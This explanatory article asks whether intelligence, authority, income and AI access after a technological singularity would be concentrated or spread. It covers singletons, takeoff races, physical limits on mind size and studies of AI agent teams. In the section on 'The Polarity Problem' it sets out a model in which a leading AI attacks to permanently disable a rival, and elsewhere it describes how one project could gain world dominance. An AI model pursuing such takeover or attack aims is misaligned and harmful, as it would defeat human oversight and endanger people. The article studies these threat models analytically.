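# Hierarchical or distributed: how intelligence and resources might be organised after a technological singularity

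## What can be concentrated and what can be spread

A technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which machines surpass human intelligence and technology changes too fast for people to predict or steer. In the post-singularity society that would follow, AI would far exceed human ability and do most of the thinking and production. Some writers expect such a society to be a hierarchy with one system, company or government at the top, while others expect many minds and many owners. Part of this disagreement is about words, because intelligence, authority, wealth and access to AI are different things, and a society could concentrate one while spreading another widely.

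### The singularity and the intelligence explosion

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He built on an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in the 1960s. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdoes people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The expected result is superintelligence, an AI system or group of systems that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

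Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also give the word "singularity" a strict mathematical sense in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. Under exponential growth, a quantity always takes the same time to double. Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises with the quantity. If the speed of growth is proportional to the square of the quantity, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. When the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, so infinitely many fit into two years. The singularity is the point at which the quantity would become infinite. No physical system reaches it, and Genewein and colleagues note that frictions normally bend such curves into an S-shape long before then. Nobody knows, they add, where those frictions would set in for AI that improves AI. In ordinary use, the word refers to the rapid transition,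 whether or not growth is hyperbolic.

### Four separate questions

It is hard to say whether an AI system is one mind or many. Genewein and colleagues point out that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances running in parallel, because a computer can copy an AI system's memory as exactly as its code. They imagine huge collectives of near-identical sub-agents that pool everything they learn, and also loose markets of very different specialists. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) reports that models trained to reason step by step produce internal debates among distinct perspectives, so even one model may work somewhat like a committee.

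Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, offered a rough test for software in *what does decentralization really mean*, an essay that the Foundation for Economic Education republished. A system passes if it could be cut in half, users included, and both halves would keep working independently. The English language passes, while a traditional corporation fails. A blockchain, which is a shared record that many computers maintain together, also fails because everyone on it must agree on one record, even though it has no central machine or owner.

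Buterin counts the computers in a system separately from the people or organisations that hold decision rights, which are the authority to decide how an asset is used. His plainest example is the content delivery network, in which one company runs servers scattered across many places to store copies of web pages close to their readers.

Ownership concerns who receives the income from an asset and who may sell it. The owner of a family shop also decides how to run it. In a large listed company, the shareholders receive the profits while executives make nearly all the decisions. An AI system could likewise earn money for millions of people who have no say in what it does.

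The last of these is access, meaning who may use AI and on what terms. Companies that speak of "democratising" AI often mean access, but not always. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that AI companies used the phrase in four ways, to mean wider use, wider participation in development, wider sharing of profits, and democratic governance. Microsoft supplied examples of more than one. It promised to put AI into every application, which is about use, while its chief technology officer said it would be a failure if most of the value went to a handful of firms on the American West Coast, which is about profits. A company could put AI into every application and most of the value could still go to those few firms.

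The aims can also conflict. If voters decide to restrict a dangerous system, democratic governance reduces access to it. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI for drug discovery, which a malicious user could use to design toxins. Its use might be limited to a few licensed researchers, and everyone who needs the resulting medicines could still get them.

The number of people who take part in developing AI is a poor guide to how many minds they produce. More than 1,000 volunteers around the world built BLOOM, a single language model that works in 46 languages.

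### Two cases that come apart

Suppose one firm owns a million AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps, often on behalf of a person or firm. No central program directs them. They bid against one another for tasks, and each has knowledge that the others lack. Each earns $20,000 a year above its running costs. The intelligence is about as distributed as it can be, but the firm collects $20 billion a year and can pause, retrain or delete any agent.

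A million is a plausible number. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows roughly tenfold a year. Ten more years at that pace would multiply it by ten billion. For every AI instance that can run today, ten billion could then run, which is more than the number of people alive. They stress that the estimate is very uncertain, and larger models or other uses of computing power could absorb much of the increase.

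Suppose one planning system directs all production in a country of a million people. Output is $50 billion a year. The system reinvests $10 billion and divides the rest equally, so each resident receives $40,000. Economic planning is then completely concentrated while income is spread equally.

| | One firm, a million agents | One planner, equal dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Spread over a million agents | In one system |
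| Decision rights | With the firm | With the residents, if they can overrule the planner; otherwise with whoever operates it |
| Income | To the firm's shareholders | Equal for all residents |
| Access to AI | For whomever the firm serves | For whomever the planner's rules admit |

Who receives the firm's $20 billion depends on who owns its shares. One person could hold them all and receive the full amount, or a public fund could hold them for a million citizens, in which case the same agents doing the same work would bring each citizen $20,000. An equal dividend doesn't give residents a vote, however. Someone has to choose the split between $10 billion for investment and $40 billion for residents, and if the residents cannot remove the operator who chooses it, that operator can end the payments at any time.

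### Measuring inequality

Economists often summarise inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It is the average income gap between all pairs of people, including each person paired with themselves, divided by twice the average income.

Four people earn $12,000, $24,000, $36,000 and $48,000, an average of $30,000. The average gap across the sixteen ordered pairings is $15,000. Dividing that by twice the average income, $60,000, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25. If one person took the whole $120,000, the average gap would be $45,000 and the coefficient 0.75, which is the maximum for four people because the sole earner is a quarter of the population. The maximum approaches 1 as the population grows. With a million residents, a single shareholder and no other income, the million-agent economy has a coefficient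 of 0.999999, compared with 0 for the planner's economy.

Very different distributions can have the same Gini coefficient. Incomes of $20,000, $20,000, $20,000 and $60,000 also give 0.25, though here three people are equal and one is rich, rather than each earning more than the last. The coefficient also ignores scale. Multiplying every income in the first group by a thousand leaves it at 0.25 but widens the gap between top and bottom from $36,000 to $36 million, which matters for any society whose output has grown enormously. The coefficient doesn't measure power either, so an economy can score 0 under a ruler whom nobody chose. Wealth has its own Gini coefficient, which may be very different from the one for income.

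### Singletons and multipolar orders

The usual terms for describing how authority is distributed come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would therefore not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to challenge it.

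In a multipolar order, several independent powers, human or AI, each control substantial resources, and none can overrule all the rest. Bostrom uses "multipolar" for a world in which opposing agencies have significant powers. The term describes who holds power at the highest level, but not how many minds there are or how income is divided.

Bostrom gives very different examples of what a singleton could be: a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart, or a moral code that enforces itself. Such a code might tell its followers to treat one another better than outsiders. Once enough agents follow it and can check on one another easily enough, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may spread to everyone without any ruler. Bostrom counts the code as a singleton if it prescribes enough to coordinate behaviour across the world.

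A singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, need not run daily life. It might contain many kinds of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, so unobtrusively that the inhabitants would hardly notice it. The agents below it would then make almost every decision.

Hierarchy does not by itself imply inequality. A world republic could tax heavily and pay everyone the same. Conversely, if ten rulers split the world's income evenly among themselves, the order would be multipolar, but the Gini coefficient across eight billion people would still round to 1. Bostrom lists extreme inequality among the problems that a singleton could prevent. He has in mind a state, an elite or an individual who gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to seize enormous resources.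 He adds that the winner might then form a singleton, but that a singleton set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

Later literature calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The holder might decline to use it. A singleton can also arise without such a lead, through treaties or a code like the one above.

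### Who has imagined which future

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to a long trend towards larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies, and to technologies such as surveillance that could help one authority keep control. The trend is suggestive, but it has never included the last step, from a few great powers to one. Bostrom also allowed that other technologies, such as cryptography, might work against a singleton.

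In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) instead pictured a competitive world in which software copies of human brains work in crowded cities for wages near subsistence. Their makers could train a copy once and duplicate it a million times. Many firms, cities and clans of copies hold power in that world, and Hanson expects the cities and firms to be more unequal than today's.

A third tradition starts from the internet. In *The Global Brain*, Francis Heylighen describes an intelligence that is not located in any single person or computer but emerges from the interactions of billions of people and their devices. *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, a history of the idea, goes further and claims that no individual, organisation or machine controls the system. That second claim does not follow from the first. The content delivery network is managed from one place even though its machines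 are spread around the world, and a planetary network of minds could also have an owner.

Evans and colleagues, who also expect the next intelligence explosion to be social and plural, treat divided control as something people would have to build. They propose that governments run their own AI systems to check those of companies and of other branches of government. A labour department's AI, for example, might audit a corporation's hiring algorithm. Buterin writes that the number of computers and the number of controllers can vary quite independently, but that putting everything on a few computers often leads to having only a few controllers, which is a risk for any such scheme.

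## Whether one AI project can pull decisively ahead

The first company or government to build AI that can do AI research might gain a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world. The leading developers are only a few months apart, but even a lead that short could matter if AI improves fast enough during those months and rivals cannot copy the leader's methods in time.

### What six months is worth

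Suppose project A is six months ahead of project B. If capability doubles every year, A's AI is 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as capable as B's. If it doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes A's AI 2^6, or 64, times as capable.

People usually expect such a change of pace because they think AI will take over the research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. This faster growth makes little difference while AI does a small share of the work, but once its share rivals the human one, total research effort starts to grow at close to AI's rate.

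Suppose A automates its research first. Its AI starts doubling in capability every month, while B, six months behind, still doubles yearly. Six months later, A's AI is 64 times better and B's has just reached the level A's started from, so the ratio between them has risen from 1.4 to 64. B then automates its research too. The ratio stays at 64 as long as both double monthly, but if A runs into limits and stalls, B reaches the same level six months later. A's lead could therefore be huge but temporary, and A would have to use it before B caught up.

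Having 64 times the capability also doesn't mean having 64 times the power. MacAskill and Moorhouse combined the effects of larger training runs, better algorithms and improvements made after the main training, and found that in early 2025 AI was advancing as if training compute were growing more than thirtyfold a year. At that rate, a six-month lead was already equivalent to more than five times the training compute, but it didn't let anyone dominate their rivals.

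AI progress has sped up since the early 2020s. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates one acceleration to April 2024, when the best score on its index of capability tests began to rise almost twice as fast as before. AP (2026) reported an assessment by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was developing AI about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier. However, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* noted in August 2026 that humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

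### Hanson and Yudkowsky on who shares the gains

In 2008 Robin Hanson debated this question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky thought that takeoff, the rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence, could be local, meaning that one project, perhaps a small one, might pass everyone else within weeks or even hours. He argued that people have improved their tools and institutions for millennia but have never been able to redesign their own brains, whereas a self-improving AI could redesign itself. He also expected general intelligence to depend on a few deep insights, which one team could find first.

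Hanson expected many projects to share in the takeoff. In his view, most innovation consists of many small improvements, and a capable system owes more to accumulated knowledge than to an ingenious core design. No team can produce more than a small fraction of those improvements and that knowledge, so each does best by buying, selling and copying parts. A project that improved itself in isolation would be competing with everyone else's combined improvements. Hanson also expected growth to speed up, and has argued that the whole world economy might one day double in weeks or months. He and Yudkowsky differed mainly on whether the gains would spread beyond the project that made them.

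Events since then have given both Yudkowsky and Hanson some support. A few general methods did achieve a lot, as Yudkowsky expected, but several companies exploited them at nearly the same time. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested something close to Hanson's point about accumulated knowledge. They trained small models using different combinations of the public model designs and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, millions of times fewer than a frontier model needs, so the balance between data and design could be different for frontier models.

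### How long a takeoff lasts

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that whether one project pulls decisively ahead depends largely on how long takeoff lasts. If it takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before another begins. If it takes decades, others have time to catch up. For anything in between, the outcome also depends on the size of the lead and how easily followers can copy the leader.

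He also gave an example in which progress is slow at first. A project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to a crossover point, after which the AI drives most of its further improvement. It then needs three more months to reach strong superintelligence. If the next project is six months behind, the leader finishes in month 12 and the follower doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

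It would still have to use that advantage. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this step in *The Polarity Problem*. The leading AI wants to disable its rival permanently, and the rival wants to build a defence first. Three durations decide the result: the lag between the two systems, the time the leader needs to prepare an attack, and the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. There is a single winner if

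attack time < lag + defence time.

If the rival lags the leader by 60 days, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3, the leader strikes long before the rival's defence is ready. If the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a defence still takes 3, the rival's defence is ready on day 18 and both survive. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow for some uncertainty in these figures, the probability of a single winner is close to 100% in the first case and about 0.3% in the second.

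They think it fairly likely that attacks will be quicker to prepare than defences, at least at first. If an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker gets in. A defender with the resources to find nearly all the flaws is much safer. The number of rivals also matters, because the leader has to beat every one of them. The leader may hold back if it is unsure that it is ahead, or if a failed attack would lead to lost trade or retaliation.

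The length of takeoff cancels out of the inequality because both systems go through it. So in this model, unlike in Bostrom's example, it makes no difference whether progress is steady or comes mostly near the end. This follows from the assumption that a finished defence always holds, however strong the attacker. That is hard to believe when the attacker is 64 times as capable as the defender, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that later versions of the model could make success depend on relative strength. They also assume that the two sides cannot reach a bargain that both would keep.

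### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the research group Forethought, distinguishes the ways AI could speed up its own progress.

The scenario that most favours a single winner is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves algorithms, data and training methods while the stock of chips stays about the same. This requires no new factories, so it could happen quickly inside one company, and outsiders might not notice.

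In an AI-technology explosion, AI also designs better chips, but very few firms can make the most advanced chips or the machines that print them. A leading AI developer would need those firms' cooperation, and they could sell to its rivals or demand a share of the gains.

In a full industrial explosion, AI and robots also produce the chips, building the chip factories and the power stations and mines that supply them. Construction takes years and is hard to hide, so more companies and countries could join in. But one with a much larger industrial base might still outgrow the others.

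The three could also happen in sequence. If the software stage comes first and goes far enough, one project might dominate before anyone starts building a new factory. The main question is therefore how far software can improve without more chips.

### The case for many winners

A small lead can become a runaway one only if the leader's capability doubles in much less time than its closest rival needs to catch up. A developer that takes three to six months to train each new model can complete only one or two rounds of improvement in a six-month lead. Rounds have become shorter. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* that Anthropic had new internal models in August, September and November 2026. Even at one round every month or two, a six-month lead allows only three to six rounds, and each would have to bring a very large gain.

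Returns to extra effort may also diminish. A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls less with each extra unit of computing power, and lower loss doesn't reliably bring a matching gain in ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites an estimate by METR that loss at OpenAI has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Progress on measures of what the models can do sped up much less, and researchers disagree about why. The supply of chips and electricity also limits how fast a project can advance, because even a very intelligent system would need months or years to get much more of either.

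The leader would then have to turn intelligence into power before its rivals caught up. Breaking into their computers might be quick, but winning elections takes years, and earning enough money to buy up the world's chips probably does too. A project that could beat any single competitor might still lose to several working together.

Diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion, though. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains the usual test, which is a ratio called *r*:

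*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input.

If *r* is above 1, each improvement adds enough research capacity to make the next one come sooner, and progress explodes; below 1, it fizzles out. Suppose efficiency has been tripling every year. If research input has been doubling every year, *r* is about 1.6 and the model predicts an explosion, but if input has been quadrupling, *r* is about 0.8 and the model predicts a fizzle. So the fact that AI research has needed ever more money and people to keep up its pace points to a fizzle only if those inputs have grown faster than efficiency.

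Even a fizzle could leave one project far ahead if it automated research before the others. Take *r* = 0.5, so that efficiency rises with the square root of research input, and suppose automation multiplies one project's input by 100. Its algorithms become ten times as efficient. The same chips can then run ten times as many AI researchers, which raises efficiency by a further factor of about 3.2, then 1.8, and so on. These factors shrink at each step, and their product approaches 100. If efficiency normally triples every year, a hundredfold gain is about four years of progress.

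This calculation overstates the leader's advantage because it leaves out the chips that AI researchers need to test their ideas. A hundred times as many researchers with the same chips would spend much of their time waiting. The rival would also get the same hundredfold gain once it automated its own research. Diminishing returns limit how far ahead the leader can get, but that limit may be high, and a rival that automates six months later could be badly outmatched until then.

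### How far apart the leaders are

Anthropic scores models on its own version of Epoch AI's index. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 176.4. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 174.6, in August and Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 177.4, in September, so OpenAI was two or three months behind on this measure. The true gap may be smaller, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's models as the public gets them.

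Products are an imperfect guide to who is ahead, since both companies have stronger unreleased models. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 in November, almost seven points above anything the company sold, but Anthropic had no score for OpenAI's unreleased model. At least in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, if even the front-runners do not know how far apart they are, each has more reason to protect itself than to risk an attack.

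A leader can also give up some of its lead on purpose. On 30 November Anthropic said it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Six weeks is around half of a two- or three-month lead.

### Whether algorithms spread more easily than chips

A rival can acquire an idea by hiring the person who had it, but it has to buy or build its own chips. A lead that rests on algorithms might therefore be easier to overcome than one that rests on hardware. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Our World in Data estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took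 about 9.4 × 10^26.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for any plan to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov, another user, replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. He reasoned that if Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a follower with those methods would still need 10^26 operations to match it.

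Estimates vary widely on how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. An older, widely used figure is a factor of three each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) put it at 16 to 60 for 2023 to 2025. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3 × 10^25 in a year at the old rate, and less than 2 × 10^24 at the highest rate. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the article objected that the result depends on a few models, among them Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could beat them with far less compute and no great advance in method.

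Know-how moves between companies when researchers leave. Axios reported that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with several top researchers to start a company that would automate machine-learning research, and that Lilian Weng had left the laboratory she co-founded to lead work on self-improving AI at OpenAI. Companies try to keep their know-how from rivals. When METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers".

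Some methods help little without a lot of chips. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. It might make a training run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient, but make one of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A small developer that obtained the design would gain almost nothing. Finding new methods also takes chips. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, generating training data and the later stages of training.

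How much a rival loses by being late depends on which estimate is right. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, using methods that are six months old is like having 1.7 times fewer chips. A rival with as many chips as the leader could tolerate that, but one with a tenth of the chips would be far behind even if it knew all the leader's methods. If the requirement falls sixtyfold a year, keeping methods secret for six months helps the leader as much as having nearly eight times the chips, which is close to the tenfold advantage in the previous example.

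## Whether intelligence works better as one system or many

Whoever leads in AI could use the same chips to run one tightly connected system or millions of separate ones. Which works better is partly an engineering question. Physics limits how large a single mind can be and still think fast. Within that limit, the answer depends on how much a task gains from being divided and how much is lost because the parts have to keep one another informed. Researchers have begun to measure both with teams of AI agents.

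### How large a fast mind can be

A nerve signal travels at roughly 100 metres a second, so it crosses a 10-centimetre brain in about a millisecond. A neuron takes about as long to complete one cycle of activity. News from the far side of the brain therefore arrives within about one step of the brain's own working, and distant regions can act together. Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a review of the limits on very large computers, expresses this as a ratio:

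*S* = length ÷ (signal speed × time per step).

For the brain, *S* is 0.1 ÷ (100 × 0.001), which is 1. If *S* were 1,000, each part would wait a thousand steps for a signal from the other side and would mostly have to act on its own.

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a machine that worked at the brain's pace but used light for its signals could be 300 km across and still be as closely integrated as a brain. A mind a million times faster would take a step every nanosecond. Light covers only 30 centimetres in that time, so the mind could be only about that wide and still be as closely integrated.

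The limit is looser if the parts only have to agree by the end of each thought. The human mind as a whole acts over hundreds of milliseconds, so Sandberg calculates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend 30,000 km, more than twice the width of the Earth. At a million times that speed, the limit falls to 30 metres, enough to fill a large hall. A signal to the opposite side of the world takes at least 67 milliseconds, which would feel like eighteen and a half hours to the faster mind.

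A computer also has to get rid of its heat. Doubling the width of a sphere gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so a large computer runs hotter than a small one with the same parts. Sandberg's later blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives the largest possible radius for a sphere that cools only by radiating from its surface:

*R* = 3σ*T*⁴ ÷ *P*.

Here *T* is the highest temperature the material can stand, *P* is the heat each cubic metre produces, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to radiated heat. Sandberg takes 3,600 kelvin as the point above which molecular matter melts. At 100 watts per cubic centimetre, the radius can be no more than 29 centimetres. At the heat a human brain produces per unit of volume, it could reach 2 km. Pumped coolant and large external radiators allow bigger machines, but the pipes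 take up room and lengthen the paths signals travel.

Slower hardware gives off much less heat. In one of Sandberg's examples, cutting the speed to 3% cuts the heat a thousandfold and raises the maximum radius from 470 metres to 470 km. The larger machine does about 30 million times as much computing in total, but it is much less unified. At the slower pace, each region whose parts can stay in step is about 32 times as wide, but the whole machine is 1,000 times as wide, so it contains some 30,000 times as many regions. A big, cold, loosely connected machine would therefore do the most computation, though a small, hot one would produce unified thought the quickest.

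Sandberg suggests that very large minds could cope with delay as people do. In the brain, fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower high-level ones step in when needed. People regularly feel that they consciously started actions that lower levels began hundreds of milliseconds earlier, and they still feel like a single mind. He conjectures that more such levels would let a much larger mind stay unified. In *Exploitation and cooperation in ecology, government, business, and AI*, which draws lessons for AI design from ecological networks, Phil Goetz likewise expects small local units to do most of the computing in an AI society, though the boundaries between individuals might be unclear.

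These limits are a reason to build in modules, but the modules can still share the same goals. Two copies of an AI on opposite sides of the Earth can't consult each other at every step, but if they start with the same aims and rules, they will often make the same choice anyway. Distance mainly causes differences in what they know. Those differences might make the copies diverge over time, and a designer who wanted them to remain one system would have to realign them, with the communication delay limiting how quickly that could happen.

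### The case for many minds

Evans and colleagues think the idea of a single giant mind is almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Among primates, intelligence rose with group size. Language let people build on what others had learned, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions manage things that no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without knowing how they served the economy.

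Their evidence from AI is the internal debate, or "society of thought", in the written reasoning of the language models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Experiments that prompted and strengthened this debate showed that it accounted for the models' advantage on hard problems. No one had trained the models to debate in this way, and conversational behaviour increased even when developers rewarded models only for correct answers.

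This is good evidence that varied perspectives help, but in each case one model produced all of them. The debaters shared the same parameters and could all read the same text. A single system may therefore be able to get much of the benefit of a group without having to manage one. Evans and colleagues imagine an agent that copies itself to tackle a hard problem, gives the copies different subtasks and recombines the results.

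In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler gave a different argument for many systems. He argued that people mostly want AI to do particular jobs, such as translating a text, designing a chip or testing a new drug. A separate service can do each job within a set budget and deadline, and it needs no long-term goals of its own. Some services would develop and improve others, so AI research could speed up without any one system rewriting itself. Together, the services could match the abilities of a superintelligent agent. But many valuable jobs, such as running a company, involve several services and last for years. Somebody has to combine the outputs, and an AI that did so for long enough would closely resemble the general agent that Drexler argued was unnecessary.

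Heylighen's global brain is the loosest of these arrangements, since its intelligence lies in the links between billions of people and machines. Communication delays are not a great obstacle while the participants think at human speed. Sandberg estimated the ratio *S* for the internet of 1999 at about 3, only slightly worse than the brain's. But if the participants thought a million times faster over the same cables, the ratio would be about 3 million, and the network would behave more like separate communities exchanging slow messages than like a single brain. Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, wanted AI to raise humans to its own level before each of its upgrades, which would limit its progress to the pace at which biological brains can safely change.

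### One agent against a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether several agents do better than one. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-5 nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Teams and single agents got the same tools and the same total budget of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, so each member of a team had fewer tokens to use than an agent working alone.

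The single agent was compared with four team structures. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In a decentralised team, the agents debated in rounds until they reached a consensus. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divided the work, checked the results and combined them. A hybrid team had an orchestrator but also let the agents talk to one another. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the change with three of the team structures, as a percentage of that rate.

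| Task | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

On a sixth test, of command-line work, independent teams did 1.7% better than one agent and centralised teams did 19.2% worse. Each combination faced only 20 problems on this test and on the software test, so small differences there mean little. Across all six tests, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%, because large gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

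The agents' logs help explain the extremes. In the financial task, a single agent ran out of steps before it had searched widely enough. A centralised team could send one agent to the news, another to company filings and a third to the effects on operations, then combine their findings. In the Minecraft task, which was to craft objects, a single agent needed three steps to make a stone wall: look up the recipe, place the stones and craft. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and had a second check an inventory that all the agents could already see, while a third did the only necessary work.

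Centralised teams did better than decentralised ones on finance and software but worse on the other three tasks in the table, so neither form of coordination was better overall. Independent teams did badly almost everywhere, but their answers were joined without being compared, and a simple majority vote might have removed many of their mistakes. Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, against 7.8 for decentralised teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. Those figures estimate the extra work created by coordination failures. The rate of failed tasks rose only to about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

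Agents in a team use much of their computing budget to communicate with each other. A single agent needed about 7 turns per task, a decentralised team 26 and a centralised team 28. According to the curve Kim and colleagues fitted, doubling the number of agents slightly more than triples the number of turns, so on a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four has very little left for reasoning.

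Extra agents also tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve about 45% of the problems, because there was less to gain and the coordination overhead stayed the same. On the software and command-line tests, this threshold correctly predicted whether extra agents would help or hurt in 94% of cases. The threshold still calls for some caution, because the statistical term that tests it most directly was no longer significant under the strictest check, which accounts for the study having only six kinds of task.

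On web research, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with weak workers and a strong orchestrator. This held for all three companies' models, so an AI hierarchy need not have its most capable member at the top.

### Planned and self-organised teams

A team that doesn't raise the quality of the work may still finish it sooner. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, compared the speed of agent teams with Amdahl's law, a rule from the 1960s for computers with several processors. If a fraction *p* of a job can run in parallel on *n* processors, then

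speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

When 90% of a job can run in parallel, five agents can finish it at most 3.6 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can finish it more than ten times as fast. When only half can run in parallel, these limits fall to 1.7 times and twice as fast.

Each team had one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, and each job consisted of twenty small programming tasks. In some jobs almost all the tasks could be done in parallel, while in others most had to wait for earlier ones. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the median team worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents chose their own tasks, the median team was slower than a single agent, working at 0.88 times its speed.

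The self-organised agents wrote to the same file at the same time, overwrote one another's finished work and started tasks before the earlier stages existed. They failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for the preassigned teams. They also sent many more messages and had more rounds in which they talked but completed nothing.

Self-organised agents did have one advantage in that they could pick up whatever was unfinished, whereas everyone in a preassigned team may have to wait for the slowest member. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average of the others was 2.64 seconds with fixed assignments and 1.42 seconds without.

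This was a favourable test of central planning. The researchers knew in advance which tasks depended on which, so no AI manager had to spend time working that out. A real planner would have to discover the structure of the job, and might get it wrong. Even a perfect plan often took a lot of computation. On mostly sequential jobs, preassigned teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent on average, and were 1.13 times as fast.

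### What changes with better models and fairer comparisons

A team of agents may beat a single agent only because it uses more computation. *PACE* (2026) tested this by comparing debate among several agents with having one model answer the same question several times and choosing its most common answer. When both methods used the same number of tokens on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, debate scored 1.5 percentage points lower, a difference well within the margin of error. The test used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger models.

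Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, found something similar when comparing a single agent that checked bank credit memos against six requirements at once with a team that divided the requirements up. On three of the four models, the team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of the defects that carried an explanation, but it also raised more false alarms. On the two Claude models, running the single agent three times and flagging anything it found in any run gave better overall accuracy than the team. This comparison was exploratory, and the team's results also changed with the wording of its instructions.

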